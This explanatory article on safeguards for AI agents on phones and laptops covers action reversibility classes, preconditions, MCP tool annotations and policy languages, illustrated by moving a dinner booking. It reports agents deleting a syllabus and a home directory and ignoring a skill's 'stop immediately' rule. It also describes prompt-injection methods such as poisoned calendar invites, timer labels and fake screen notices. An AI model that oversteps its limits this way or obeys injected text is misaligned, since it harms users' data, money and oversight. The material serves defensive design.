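# Preconditions, transactions and audit trails for AI agent actions on phones and personal computers

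## How AI agents act on phones and computers

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user, often several in a row. Unlike a chatbot, which can suggest a restaurant, an agent can also book the table. On phones and laptops, agents now send messages, delete files, change bookings and buy things. Apple released its newest agent, Siri AI, with iOS 27 in September 2026. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, reported that David Pogue had tried 125 requests on it. Google is building the same kind of ability into Gemini, its assistant for Android. Both products are at an early stage. According to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026), Siri already handles some tasks inside apps, and Apple is exploring more.

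Many of these actions have side effects, which are changes outside the model, such as a deleted photo, a sent message or a payment. These changes remain after the user closes the conversation.

An ordinary errand shows how much can hang on one request. Ana has a restaurant table for four on Friday and asks her phone to move the dinner to Saturday. The agent then has five things to do:

1. Read the calendar to find Friday's dinner.
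2. Cancel Friday's table. This is free until Thursday at 18:00 and costs 40 euros after that.
3. Book a table for Saturday at another restaurant, which takes a deposit of 60 euros and refunds it until Friday noon.
4. Message the three friends who are coming.
5. Move the calendar entry to Saturday.

Ana's one spoken sentence involves two restaurants, three other people and up to 100 euros. She did not say whether she would pay 40 euros to cancel late, or whether the agent may give up Friday's table before it has found one for Saturday. A human assistant would probably ask, but whether an agent does depends on what its makers built around the model.

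### From a request to a changed device

Apple's *Secure your app*, a developer session from June 2026, describes the cycle AI agents run in. The app sends the model a prompt containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and extra context such as upcoming calendar events. The model outputs an action. Separate software, called the executor, runs the action and returns the result to the model. The model continues to output actions in this way until it writes a final response for the user.

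For Ana, the model might request a calendar search on the first pass. The phone runs the search and returns Friday's entry, which includes the name of the restaurant. On the second pass, the model requests that the table there be cancelled, and it continues this way through the rest of the list. A developer writes the steps of an ordinary program in advance, but the model chooses each step based on the last result, so there may be no complete list of actions to inspect until the task is over.

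The model produces a tool call, a structured request to run one named function with given arguments. Other software acts on that request, so the model never directly accesses the calendar or the bank card. This separation makes safeguards possible because plain, predictable code can check the request and block it before the function runs. Apple gives developers who build their own agents a hook at this point. If the developer's code raises an error there, the tool does not run.

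### Two routes into an app

An agent can operate an app by calling functions the developer has declared, or by using the app's screen as a person would.

Apple's *App Intents* describes a framework in which developers declare an app's actions and data in a structured form, so that Siri and other system features can find and use them. For Siri to execute an action, the declaration must also follow a schema, a template that Apple has defined for a common kind of action. In Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, the presenter adopts the schema for sending a message, which specifies a recipient and content, in a sample chat app. When the presenter then asks Siri to send a message to a contact called Glow, Siri identifies the contact, fills in the fields and runs the action, which sends the message without opening the app.

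Android's counterpart is AppFunctions. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, a developer marks the functions an agent may use, a software library generates a file that lists them, and Android indexes that file. An agent with the right permission can then look up the descriptions, choose a function and run it with arguments taken from the user's words. If a user asks to add a birthday party next Monday at six, the agent calls the calendar app's "create event" function with a title and a start time. Google still labels the feature experimental and admits only a limited number of apps and agents to the whole pipeline. The connection between AppFunctions and Gemini was in a private preview as of May 2026.

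Google describes apps with these functions as behaving like "on device MCP servers". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common format for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. When its maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026, they counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

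The protocol has three parties: the model, a client (the application that hosts the model) and a server that offers tools. The client asks the server for its list of tools and receives a name, a description and the expected arguments for each. The model selects one, the client sends the call, and the result comes back through the client to the model. If a restaurant service offered a tool named `cancel_booking`, the core of the call for Ana's Friday table could look like this, without the version and client details that every request must carry:

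```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "cancel_booking",
    "arguments": { "booking_id": "friday-dinner" }
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the client pass a tool's error text to the model so that the model can correct the call and try again, for example by changing a date that the tool rejected because it was in the past. A tool can also stop midway and request more input, such as a missing detail or the user's approval. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

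The protocol does not keep track of the task. Since the July version, each request is independent, and a server cannot rely on the connection to relate one call to the next. A shop that needs to keep a basket between calls returns an identifier for it, which the model has to include in later calls. Linking Ana's five steps therefore depends largely on the model, which is the least predictable part of the system.

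Most apps offer an agent no declared functions. In these apps, an agent can use screen automation, which means reading the screen and simulating taps and typing. In February, McCullough (2026), who runs product management for Android development, announced a screen automation framework for apps without a dedicated integration. Its advantage is that the apps' developers don't have to write any code. Google began with an early preview on the Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones, for selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and Korea. The user can watch the agent's progress and take over at any point, and Google designed Gemini to alert the user before it completes a sensitive step such as a purchase.

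Safeguards are easier to build for declared calls than for screen automation. A declared call has a name and labelled arguments, so a few lines of code can refuse every call to `cancel_booking` after Thursday at 18:00 unless Ana has accepted the fee. Screen automation produces a tap at a position on the display. The same tap may open a menu on one screen and pay a deposit on the next, so software has to interpret the screen before it can tell the two apart. Google says AppFunctions gives apps "more control" than automation does.

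Apple's predefined actions cover only part of Ana's errand. They include updating a calendar event, with "Move the meeting to tomorrow" as a sample request, and unsending a message. But Apple's *App schema domains* lists thirteen areas in which apps can work with Siri, including audio, mail, photos and reminders, and restaurant bookings are not among them. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, zulfishah asked on Apple's forum what happens to apps that fit none of the templates. Another participant reported that Apple engineers had repeatedly said in a question session that Siri can take only actions that conform to the published areas. For the two bookings, which are the steps that involve money, an agent would need another method, perhaps using an MCP tool from the restaurant service or working through the screen.

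### Mistakes and attacks

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported on an agent running Anthropic's Claude that had also destroyed a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* covered a similar accident in August, in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Two press reports are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show why screening for malicious content is not enough. Neither case involved malicious content, so only a check on the destructive action itself could have helped.

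The other source of harm is prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect the agent by hiding instructions in content it reads. A language model takes in the user's request and the text of a stranger's email through the same channel, and it may follow an instruction from either. In Apple's example, a user asks an agent to organise a tea party, and the app attaches the user's upcoming events, one of which contains an instruction to delete the user's data. Anyone can put text in a calendar by sending an invitation, and Ana's agent reads the calendar in its first step.

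Apple distinguishes two effects of an injection. In what it calls data poisoning, the attacker changes the arguments of an action. For example, the user wants to message their mother, but the message goes to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action runs. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent instead opens a web page the attacker chose, with the email's text added to the address.

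The distinction between injected actions and injected arguments is useful because different checks catch them. Suppose a rule allows Ana's agent to use only calendar, booking and messaging functions while it moves the dinner. The rule blocks an injected order to delete her photos, but it allows an injected change to the restaurant that receives her 60 euros, because booking a table is part of the agent's task. Catching the second attack requires comparing the arguments with what Ana wanted, which is hard because she never named a restaurant for Saturday.

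Some injections also outlast the task in which they arrive. Even setting a kitchen timer, which seems very safe, can allow this. Apple's presenters point out that a timer may have a text label, which the model writes. An attacker can get the model to store instructions there. When the user later asks for a list of timers, those instructions enter a new, previously clean conversation.

Apple borrows a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, the "lethal trifecta", which holds that the danger is greatest when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Apple widens the last condition to any action with a side effect. An ordinary user's errand such as Ana's meets all three conditions. Vetting each tool separately would not help much, because a calendar reader and a messaging tool can each be harmless alone but leak a user's diary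 when combined. In March the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) observed that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session.

Apple describes preventing such injections as an open research problem. It advises developers to start with deterministic protections, which behave the same way every time, because they are easier to audit and reason about than a model's tendency to ignore suspicious text. The same advice applies equally to the accidental deletions.

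### Three safeguards, and five questions to Apple

Three safeguards would help Ana. A precondition is something software can check that must be true before an action may run, such as "device unlocked" or "user has confirmed". A transaction groups steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, which keeps Ana from ending up with no table on either night. An audit trail records what the agent did, when, and on whose authority, so that someone can review it afterwards.

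The record matters because a result can look successful even when a step went wrong. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) drew together three days of discussion among thirty experts in Valencia. They warn that a human supervisor may see only the final output and miss an important event that happened earlier, in a tool call or a third-party service. For example, Ana's phone could correctly show that dinner is now on Saturday but omit the 40 euros.

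The MCP specification recommends that a human be able to deny tool calls, and that clients ask for confirmation on sensitive operations and log tool use for audit. These provisions use the word "should", which in technical standards means that a client can ignore them for good reason and still comply.

In June 2026 a developer asked Apple five questions about its platform in a post titled *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*. The first was whether there is a standard way to mark an action as needing the user's explicit approval, or whether each developer must build one. The second was how an app should keep the model from carrying out irreversible actions by itself, and whether the app can declare a risk level that the system respects. The third was what an app can learn about whether the user has authenticated, and how it should require stronger authentication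 for sensitive operations. The developer also asked whether Apple supports an audit trail of what Siri AI did on the user's behalf, and what happens when an action fails or only partly completes during a longer task.

An Apple support engineer answered none of the five questions, replying that the question session was about a different framework and suggesting the main forums. Apple's security session from the same month addresses some of these issues. The system can ask for confirmation when it rates an action as high-risk, and apps can require the device to be unlocked. The session doesn't cover audit trails or half-finished tasks.

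## Sorting actions by how far they can be undone

Before choosing safeguards, a developer has to list every action available to the agent and the side effects of each. Apple's presenters make such a list for Loose Leaf, an invented social network for tea drinkers. Ordering tea can cost the user money, posting to the public feed can leak private information, and deleting a photo can lose data, especially if the app has no undo.

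The developer then needs to ask how far each effect can be undone, separately from how much harm it does. A thumbs-up sent to the wrong friend is permanent but trivial. A mistaken hotel booking may be refundable but still tie up 2,000 euros for a week. For this reason, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a set of labels for agent actions that it keeps separate from severity.

### Five classes and their tests

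The classes below adapt Waghmare and Sufi's scheme to phones and laptops, where many actions stay reversible only for a while.

| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing changes, and nobody outside learns anything. | Looking up Friday's dinner |
| Restorable | The device has the full earlier state, the agent can write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. | Renaming a private note |
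| Restorable until a deadline | The same conditions hold, but only until a known time. | Moving a photo to a trash folder; sending an email that the app holds back for 30 seconds |
| Compensable | A known further action leads to a result the user accepts, at a cost known in advance. | Booking a hotel that charges a cancellation fee |
| Not recoverable | None of the other tests is met. | Sending a message that a friend then reads |

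The test for "restorable" combines three conditions from Waghmare and Sufi, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold. For example, a log might hold the complete old text of a document that the agent no longer has permission to edit. An agent might also put back an old public profile exactly, but only after colleagues have read the new one.

Waghmare and Sufi add that an action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and that an action without a label counts as irreversible. They also have a class for recoveries that need another person or an unpredictable amount of effort, such as regaining access to an account. In the table above, actions that need such recoveries belong under "not recoverable", because nobody can say in advance what the recovery will take.

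The cost of compensation is often uncertain. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a paper on automated planning, distinguishes the lowest cost at which a reversal might succeed from a budget that covers every outcome. If a shop might refund a coat in full or deduct 15 euros for a missing label, the safer figure to put in the list is 15 euros. The paper suggests that an agent with no acceptable guaranteed budget could turn to a human before acting.

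Researchers disagree about how to classify sent messages. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any content deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can later delete the stored copy. Both views fit some emails, since a correction repairs a wrong meeting time quite well but does nothing about a medical report sent to the wrong person. Simple software can't reliably tell these emails apart, so "not recoverable" is the better default.

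### Checking that an undo works

An undo button is weak evidence that an action is restorable. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having software edit a file, letting a second writer change another paragraph, and then undoing the software's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. Another method, which compared the saved copy with both sets of changes, removed only the software's edit. If both writers had changed the same line, this method stopped and left the file alone.

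The same thing could happen to Ana. Suppose the agent moves her dinner to Saturday in a calendar she shares with her sister, and her sister then adds the restaurant's address. If the agent undoes the move by restoring its saved copy of the entry, the address disappears. Before restoring the copy, the agent has to check that nobody has changed the entry since the move.

Closing a browser tab was even less predictable. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost unsaved text in a rich text editor. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often undo fails in general. But they show that a developer can't tell an action's class from its name and has to test recovery in the app itself.

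### Four things people mean by "undo"

When Ana presses a stop button halfway through the errand, she may expect the phone to put everything back. The software could respond in four ways, and only one of them does that:

- **Cancelling** asks an action that is already running to stop. The request can come too late. The current Model Context Protocol specification warns that a cancellation notice may arrive after the work has finished.
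- **Stopping later steps** keeps the agent from starting anything new. Friday's table stays cancelled, but the friends get no message.
- **Rollback** restores the earlier state exactly. It works only for data that the system controls, such as the calendar entry.
- **Compensation** takes a new action to make up for the old one, such as cancelling Saturday's booking to get the deposit back. The restaurant still has a record of both.

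A button labelled "Cancel" can mislead the user. *“Canceled” Doesn’t Mean It Didn’t Happen*, a company blog post (Bartak, 2026), recommends that if the agent doesn't know whether a message went out, it should keep the status as unknown and check with the sending service, without automatically sending the message again.

### Hard cases

A user can usually undo setting a kitchen timer by deleting it. But if the timer's text label contains injected instructions, as in Apple's example, deleting the timer no longer helps once the model has read the label in a later conversation.

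An action should be classed by its arguments as well as its name. An eight-minute timer with no label is restorable. But if the model wrote a label after reading a stranger's email, the timer can carry untrusted text into a later conversation, so it should be in the same class as the worst action that conversation could take. Similarly, under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, each tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and a rule can lower the class only for a narrow, exactly described use of the tool. Apple likewise concluded that its system could not always skip confirmation for timers, and the system takes the current context into account.

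Opening a web page changes nothing on the phone, but it sends the page's address to the server that hosts the page. In Apple's example of action poisoning, that is enough to give the attacker the text of the user's email. The test for whether an action is "read-only" therefore has to cover what outsiders learn from it as well as what it changes.

Waghmare and Sufi built a rule for such cases. Once an agent has read any data, the rule treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. In 29 of these, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Asking for approval before every action that writes something would have caught 18 of the 29. Their rule would have caught all 29, with the extra 11 caught because it treats web reads as possible leaks. Across 1,209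 harmless runs, it would have made 1,904 requests for approval instead of 1,895. All the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody ran the agents again with the rule in place, so the test shows which actions the rule would have stopped for approval but not what users would then have done.

Suppose an agent deletes a photo on Ana's phone, and a cloud service then removes it from her laptop and tablet, so she can't use those devices as backups. The action is restorable only for as long as the service keeps deleted items. If the agent also empties the trash folder, nothing may be left to restore. A developer has to check every place the change reaches, including other people's devices if the album is shared.

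**An action's class can change with time.** An email that the app holds back for 30 seconds is restorable during those seconds, because nobody has seen it. After that it is not recoverable. "Unsend" features are different because they act on a message that has already left, which the recipient may have read. An online order also changes class when the parcel ships, because the buyer then has to return the goods instead of just cancelling. A fixed label is wrong part of the time in such cases, so the list also needs the deadline, and the software has to work out the class when it makes the call.

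### Labelling Ana's dinner

| Step | What undoing it would take | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Nothing, as long as only the assistant receives the text | Read-only |
| Cancel Friday's table | Booking it again, if the restaurant still has it | Not recoverable |
| Book Saturday's table | Cancelling it, which is free until Friday noon and costs 60 euros after that | Compensable |
| Message three friends | A correction, which they may see only after changing their plans | Not recoverable |
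| Move the calendar entry | Writing back the saved entry, if nobody has changed it since | Restorable |

The label for Friday's table applies even though the restaurant offers free cancellation until Thursday at 18:00, because Ana may not be able to get the table back once she cancels. On a busy Friday, another guest may take it within minutes. If she cancels after the deadline, she also pays a 40-euro fee, which rebooking the table would not refund. If the restaurant agreed to hold the table for an hour, the cancellation would be reversible for that hour.

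The class of the calendar change depends on whether Ana invited her friends through the calendar, because moving the entry may then notify them. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notifications and class the action by whether someone can restore the entry, although they acknowledge that a reviewer who counts notifications might choose a higher class. For this dinner the higher class makes more sense, because the friends would learn the same thing from the notification as from the message.

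A more capable model would not change these labels because, as Zhai and colleagues point out, better planning can't recall a delivered email or reverse a settled payment. Developers can only build tools whose actions are easier to reverse or put irreversible steps late in the task. Ana's list puts the cancellation before the new booking, and the table above is a good reason to swap them.

### Who supplies the labels

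The developer of an app knows best what its functions do and is the natural person to label them. On Apple's platforms, an action that follows one of Apple's templates also inherits risk information from it. For tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, the server that offers the tool can send labels along with its description. The protocol calls these labels annotations. They arrived in March 2025 and are still part of the version released in July 2026. Four of them describe behaviour, and Model Context Protocol gives these defaults for a tool that leaves them out:

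| Annotation | What it tells the client | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment. | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it. | true |
| `idempotentHint` | The client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems. | true |

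A client that follows the defaults assumes that an unlabelled tool may be destructive, may do further damage if called again, and reaches the outside world. These assumptions are sensible, but clients have to rely on them often. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled 195 working servers with 2,766 tools between them and found that 58.8% of the tools had no annotations. Of the servers with at least one tool, 72 annotated all their tools and 122 annotated none. Automatic scanning may not make up for the missing annotations. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two coders checked 40 code repositories by hand and found 319 destructive tools, of which the study's own scanner had flagged 54.

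The annotations also fit the five classes badly. Booking Saturday's table and messaging the friends both only add something, so a server could truthfully mark them as non-destructive. The open-world hint would also apply to both, although Ana can get her deposit back but can't make her friends forget the message. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the annotations of 481 tools into their own classes, 118 came out differently from the labels they had drafted, and no combination of the hints produced "compensable".

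Even a complete set of annotations may be false. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only when the tool actually deletes the user's files. The specification therefore tells clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* says that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it can't trust. The maintainers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. They wrote in March 2026 that, in practice, most clients trust any server the user has installed. For guarantees, they recommend network controls or a sandbox, which limit what a tool can reach regardless of its annotations.

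In March 2026 the maintainers counted five proposals to extend the annotations, including one from GitHub and OpenAI staff on marking trust and sensitive data. They then set up a group to review the proposals, which can recommend changes but not make them. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists four drafts for discussion, including one for checks before a tool runs. It also leaves open whether annotations should be able to change between calls. Changeable annotations would be useful for Ana's Saturday booking, which costs 60 euros more to undo from noon on Friday.

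### Can people and models recognise an irreversible action?

With screen automation, an agent gets no label, so someone or something has to judge from the screen image whether the next tap can be undone. Apple researchers studied this problem before the current generation of agents. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) began with three levels of reversibility: instant, in several steps, and impossible without outside help. Twelve experts in workshops found these levels too simple, so the researchers added actions that can be undone only within a time limit and actions that become harder to reverse at a later stage.

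The researchers then asked 15 people to record actions that they would not want an agent to take by itself, which gave 250 recordings from common phone apps. Pairs of trained annotators labelled these recordings and samples from two existing collections. The pairs agreed 95.0% of the time on overall impact, meaning whether they would let the agent act alone, want to confirm first, or want to do it themselves. They agreed only 55.5% of the time on reversibility. People seem to find it harder to judge whether an action can be undone than whether they want to be asked first.

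Specialists also have trouble judging how far an action can be undone. Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels in the registry that accompanies *Can You Undo It?* and agreed with 75 of them, mostly choosing a more cautious class when he disagreed. The draft had classed 31 tools as restorable, and he left only one in that class. He was reviewing his own project and approved most ratings in batches after seeing an AI system's suggestions, so the numbers don't measure accuracy. They do suggest that "restorable" is the label most open to doubt.

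Zhang and colleagues also tested five language models with four styles of prompt on 1,439 recordings. Describing the categories to the models helped them predict the overall impact, but they tended to overestimate it and were unreliable on the subtler categories. Those models are now more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The study's finding about test data may be less dated. Annotators rated only 1.86% and 7.80% of the recordings in the two existing collections as having at least moderate impact, so a model can do well on such data without handling a payment or an account deletion.

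Later work tests narrower skills. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) includes 420 test examples in which a model sees a phone screen before and after an action and has to pick the step that reverses it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the answer key, so a high score means agreement with Gemini and doesn't prove that the step would have worked. *CORA* (2026) introduced Phone-Harm, a benchmark with safety labels for individual steps. These labels are useful because an otherwise harmless task can include one dangerous tap.

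An attacker can also put false information on the screen the model is judging. In a case study in *Hijacking JARVIS* (2025), a phone agent using GPT-4o saw a fake notice that an app was corrupted. It cleared the app's data without asking the user. A developer can reasonably let a model's reading of the screen move an action into a more cautious class, but not into a less cautious one.

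## Writing the conditions that must hold before an action runs

A label such as "not recoverable" tells a developer which actions need care, but a label stops nothing by itself. That is the job of a precondition, which software checks just before an action runs. A developer can write the check as a function with four inputs and three possible answers:

```
check(action, arguments, device state, origin of each argument)
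    → allow, ask or deny
```

"Allow" lets the call run. "Ask" pauses it until the user approves or refuses. "Deny" blocks it and returns the reason to the model, which can then try something else. If several rules apply to one call, the strictest result should win. The developer also has to choose a default for calls that no rule covers, and "allow" is a poor default because it lets through every action that nobody anticipated.

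Preconditions are much older than AI agents. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare described programs by stating what must be true before a piece of code runs and what will be true afterwards. Bertrand Meyer built such conditions into the programming language Eiffel in the 1980s and called them contracts. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, gave every action a list of preconditions, so a robot could push a box only if it was standing next to it. The function above needs the fourth input because an agent, unlike these earlier programs, may take its arguments from a stranger's email.

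### Kinds of condition

| Condition | What the software looks at | Example from Ana's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| User present | A recent touch, glance or spoken request | The agent pays a deposit only while Ana is using the phone. |
| Device unlocked | The lock state | Nothing changes while the phone is locked. |
| Amount or rate limit | The price, or the number of items affected | The whole errand may cost at most 100 euros. |
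| Recipient already known | Contacts, or earlier payments | Messages go only to people in Ana's contacts. |
| Origin of the arguments | Whether untrusted content supplied a value | A restaurant named in an invitation needs Ana's approval. |
| State unchanged | A version number or time stamp | The calendar entry is the same as when the agent read it. |
| Earlier step completed | The list of calls so far | The agent gives up Friday's table only after it has booked Saturday's. |

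The conditions on presence and locking protect Ana if someone else picks up her phone. They do little against prompt injection, because Ana is usually present with the phone unlocked when the attack happens. Limits help with accidents as well as attacks, but they have to count the right thing. An agent can delete a whole directory with one command, so a limit on deletions should count files instead of calls.

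A condition's reliability also depends on where its facts come from. If the model fills in the cancellation fee as an argument, it can write 0 when the fee is 40 euros. The check should get the fee from the restaurant's booking system and the lock state from the operating system.

### Rules for moving the dinner

Here is one possible set of rules for Ana's errand. A listed action runs if none of its lines applies, and the agent may not use an unlisted action to change anything.

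```
every action that changes something
    deny  if the phone is locked

book_table
    deny  if the date is not Saturday or the table is not for four
    deny  if the errand's total cost would exceed 100 euros
    ask   if there is a deposit
    ask   if untrusted content supplied the restaurant

cancel_booking
    deny  if the booking is not Friday's dinner
    deny  if the agent has not yet booked a table for Saturday
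    ask   if there is a fee

send_message
    deny  if the recipient is not in Ana's contacts
    ask   in every other case

move_event
    deny  if the event is not Friday's dinner or the new day is not Saturday
    ask   if the entry has changed since the agent read it
```

Suppose that by Wednesday afternoon Ana has approved the 60-euro deposit and the agent has booked Saturday's table. The agent then calls `cancel_booking` for Friday's dinner. The phone is unlocked, the booking is the right one, Ana has a table for Saturday, and cancelling is free until Thursday at 18:00. No line applies, so the answer is "allow".

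The agent then calls `send_message` with a phone number it found in a calendar invitation, next to the words "send the guest list here". The number isn't in Ana's contacts, so the check returns "deny" without having to detect that the invitation is an attack. The model receives the reason and can then message the three friends.

### Where a rule can live

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt. A developer writes "always ask before deleting anything", and the model usually complies. But the rule only influences the model's output, and nothing checks that output before the action runs. A rule in the prompt therefore doesn't meet the definition of a precondition.

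In *VIGIL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran agents with published skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. One skill, from the data company Databricks, included an instruction to "stop immediately" if a command-line tool was missing or outdated. The agent checked the version, found a mismatch, and carried on with the commands. In another run, an agent overwrote an existing file although the skill's instructions said never to do so. Li and colleagues place these failures in the same class as a real incident in which an autonomous agent "ran amok over a researcher's inbox".

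Two groups have measured how much it matters where a rule is placed. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks in which the agent had to verify the customer's identity before changing anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke this rule in 41.7% of tasks. Extra written instructions reduced the violation rate to 15.6%, but the share of tasks completed correctly also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%.

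Two ways of enforcing the rule in code were compared on another model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. One program tracked the phase of the conversation and offered the model only the tools for that phase. The model broke the rule about as often as it did unaided (4.4% of tasks against 4.3%), because the program sometimes had the wrong phase, and task success dropped from 46.2% to 20.0%. The other program intercepted every call that would change something and blocked it if no verification had succeeded. None of the 467 such calls ran unverified, and task success was 49.0%. The average cost per task rose from about 0.9 to 2.2 US cents. The unaided model rarely broke the rule, so the cost could be higher for a model that is blocked more often.

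In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) put their security policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt and then enforced it in code. Attacks succeeded in 22% of cases with no policy, 17% with the policy in the prompt, and 4% with enforcement. Putting the policy in the prompt did not reduce the completion of harmless tasks, but enforcement reduced it from 86% to 75%.

Code can enforce a rule in three places, and each has access to different facts:

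| Place | What it can check well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent app | The user's request, the arguments and their origin | Effects inside a script or an outside tool, and calls by other agents |
| Operating system | Lock state, user presence, and calls from every agent | Details that an app hasn't declared, such as a fee |
| Target app | Current prices and bookings, for every caller | Where the caller got its arguments |

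*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new system architecture that moves most of this work into the operating system. Before it starts, an agent submits a list of the files, websites, tools and outputs it needs, and the points where a human must confirm. The system then creates interfaces for those items only, so an agent that hasn't declared network access has no function for reaching the network. Phones don't work this way today, so a developer has to divide the rules among the device, the agent app and outside services. In Ana's case, the phone can enforce the lock, the agent app can check where the restaurant's name came from, and the restaurant's own service is the best place to enforce the fee.

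### The gap between the check and the action

A condition can be true when the software checks it but false by the time the action runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, and it could occur in two forms during Ana's errand.

An action's arguments may change after the user approves it. Suppose Ana approves a deposit of 60 euros at one restaurant, but the model then reads another web page and sends a booking for a different restaurant. If the software has stored only that Ana approved a booking, the new call runs. To prevent this, the software saves the action's name and all its arguments, builds the confirmation screen from that saved copy, and runs only a call that matches it in every field. If any field differs, it asks Ana to approve the new call. The approval should also expire and work only once, or an agent could use it again for a second deposit.

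The world may change too, even if the arguments stay the same. The agent checks the fee at 17:58 on Thursday and finds that cancelling is free, but the request reaches the restaurant at 18:01 and costs 40 euros. Matching the arguments can't catch this. The approved call has to carry the condition with it, so that the restaurant's system can check again at the moment it acts:

```json
{
  "action": "cancel_booking",
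  "arguments": { "booking_id": "friday-dinner", "max_fee_eur": 0 },
  "valid_until": "Thursday 18:00",
  "uses": 1
}
```

A service that supports `max_fee_eur` refuses the call if the fee has risen above that limit. A calendar can use a version number to refuse to move an entry that Ana's sister has just edited. If the target app offers no such field, the agent can check as late as possible, but some gap remains between the check and the action. Screen automation has a similar problem, since a pop-up can appear between the screenshot and the tap.

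The research designs include parts of this remedy. AgenticOS represents permissions as tokens tied to one agent, one chain of requests and one budget, so they cannot be reused in another task. AIRGuard limits how long each grant of authority lasts, and a developer can set that limit as a deadline or a number of steps.

### Policy languages

Ana's rules above are informal, so a program can't run them. Policy languages let developers write such rules in a form that software can enforce.

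*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In its example, a user asks an agent to send 100 dollars to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the check is whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for approval. A payment to the user's son Bob goes through, while a payment to a new colleague called Bob needs approval. Other possible responses are to stop, to run a predefined action, or to have the model review its own plan.

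Wang and colleagues tested their rules on agents that write code, drive simulated cars and control household robots. Without the rules, the robot agent carried out up to 78.57% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as dropping fragile objects. With the rules, it carried out none, but its completion of safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of danger, so the result shows only that rules can stop known hazards. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robot caught 70.96% of the dangerous cases.

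AgentSpec intervenes only if a rule fires, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to the user "alice". Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the model receives an explanation when a call is blocked.

A language model writes Progent's first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside content. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. A solver, which is software that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, then compares the old and new rules. Let A(P) stand for all the calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

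A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval. An injected email might persuade the model to propose a rule that permits forwarding the inbox, but the solver would flag the addition.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data of agents doing office, banking and travel tasks. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in task completion. The initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and human review of every addition to the rules reduced it to zero. Only 6% of the rule changes were additions that needed approval.

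The researchers got the 1.0% with the software set to approve every addition automatically, to imitate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper from outside the project, points out that malicious tool results could lead the model to loosen the rules by mistake, and this criticism applies in that setting. The solver detects the loosening, but that helps only if someone then refuses it, and people may not read such requests carefully.

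Progent also has limits that matter on a phone. It doesn't cover screen automation, and, like Ana's rules, it can't stop an attack that stays within the task, such as a web page that leads the agent to choose one valid restaurant over another.

### Tracking where the data came from

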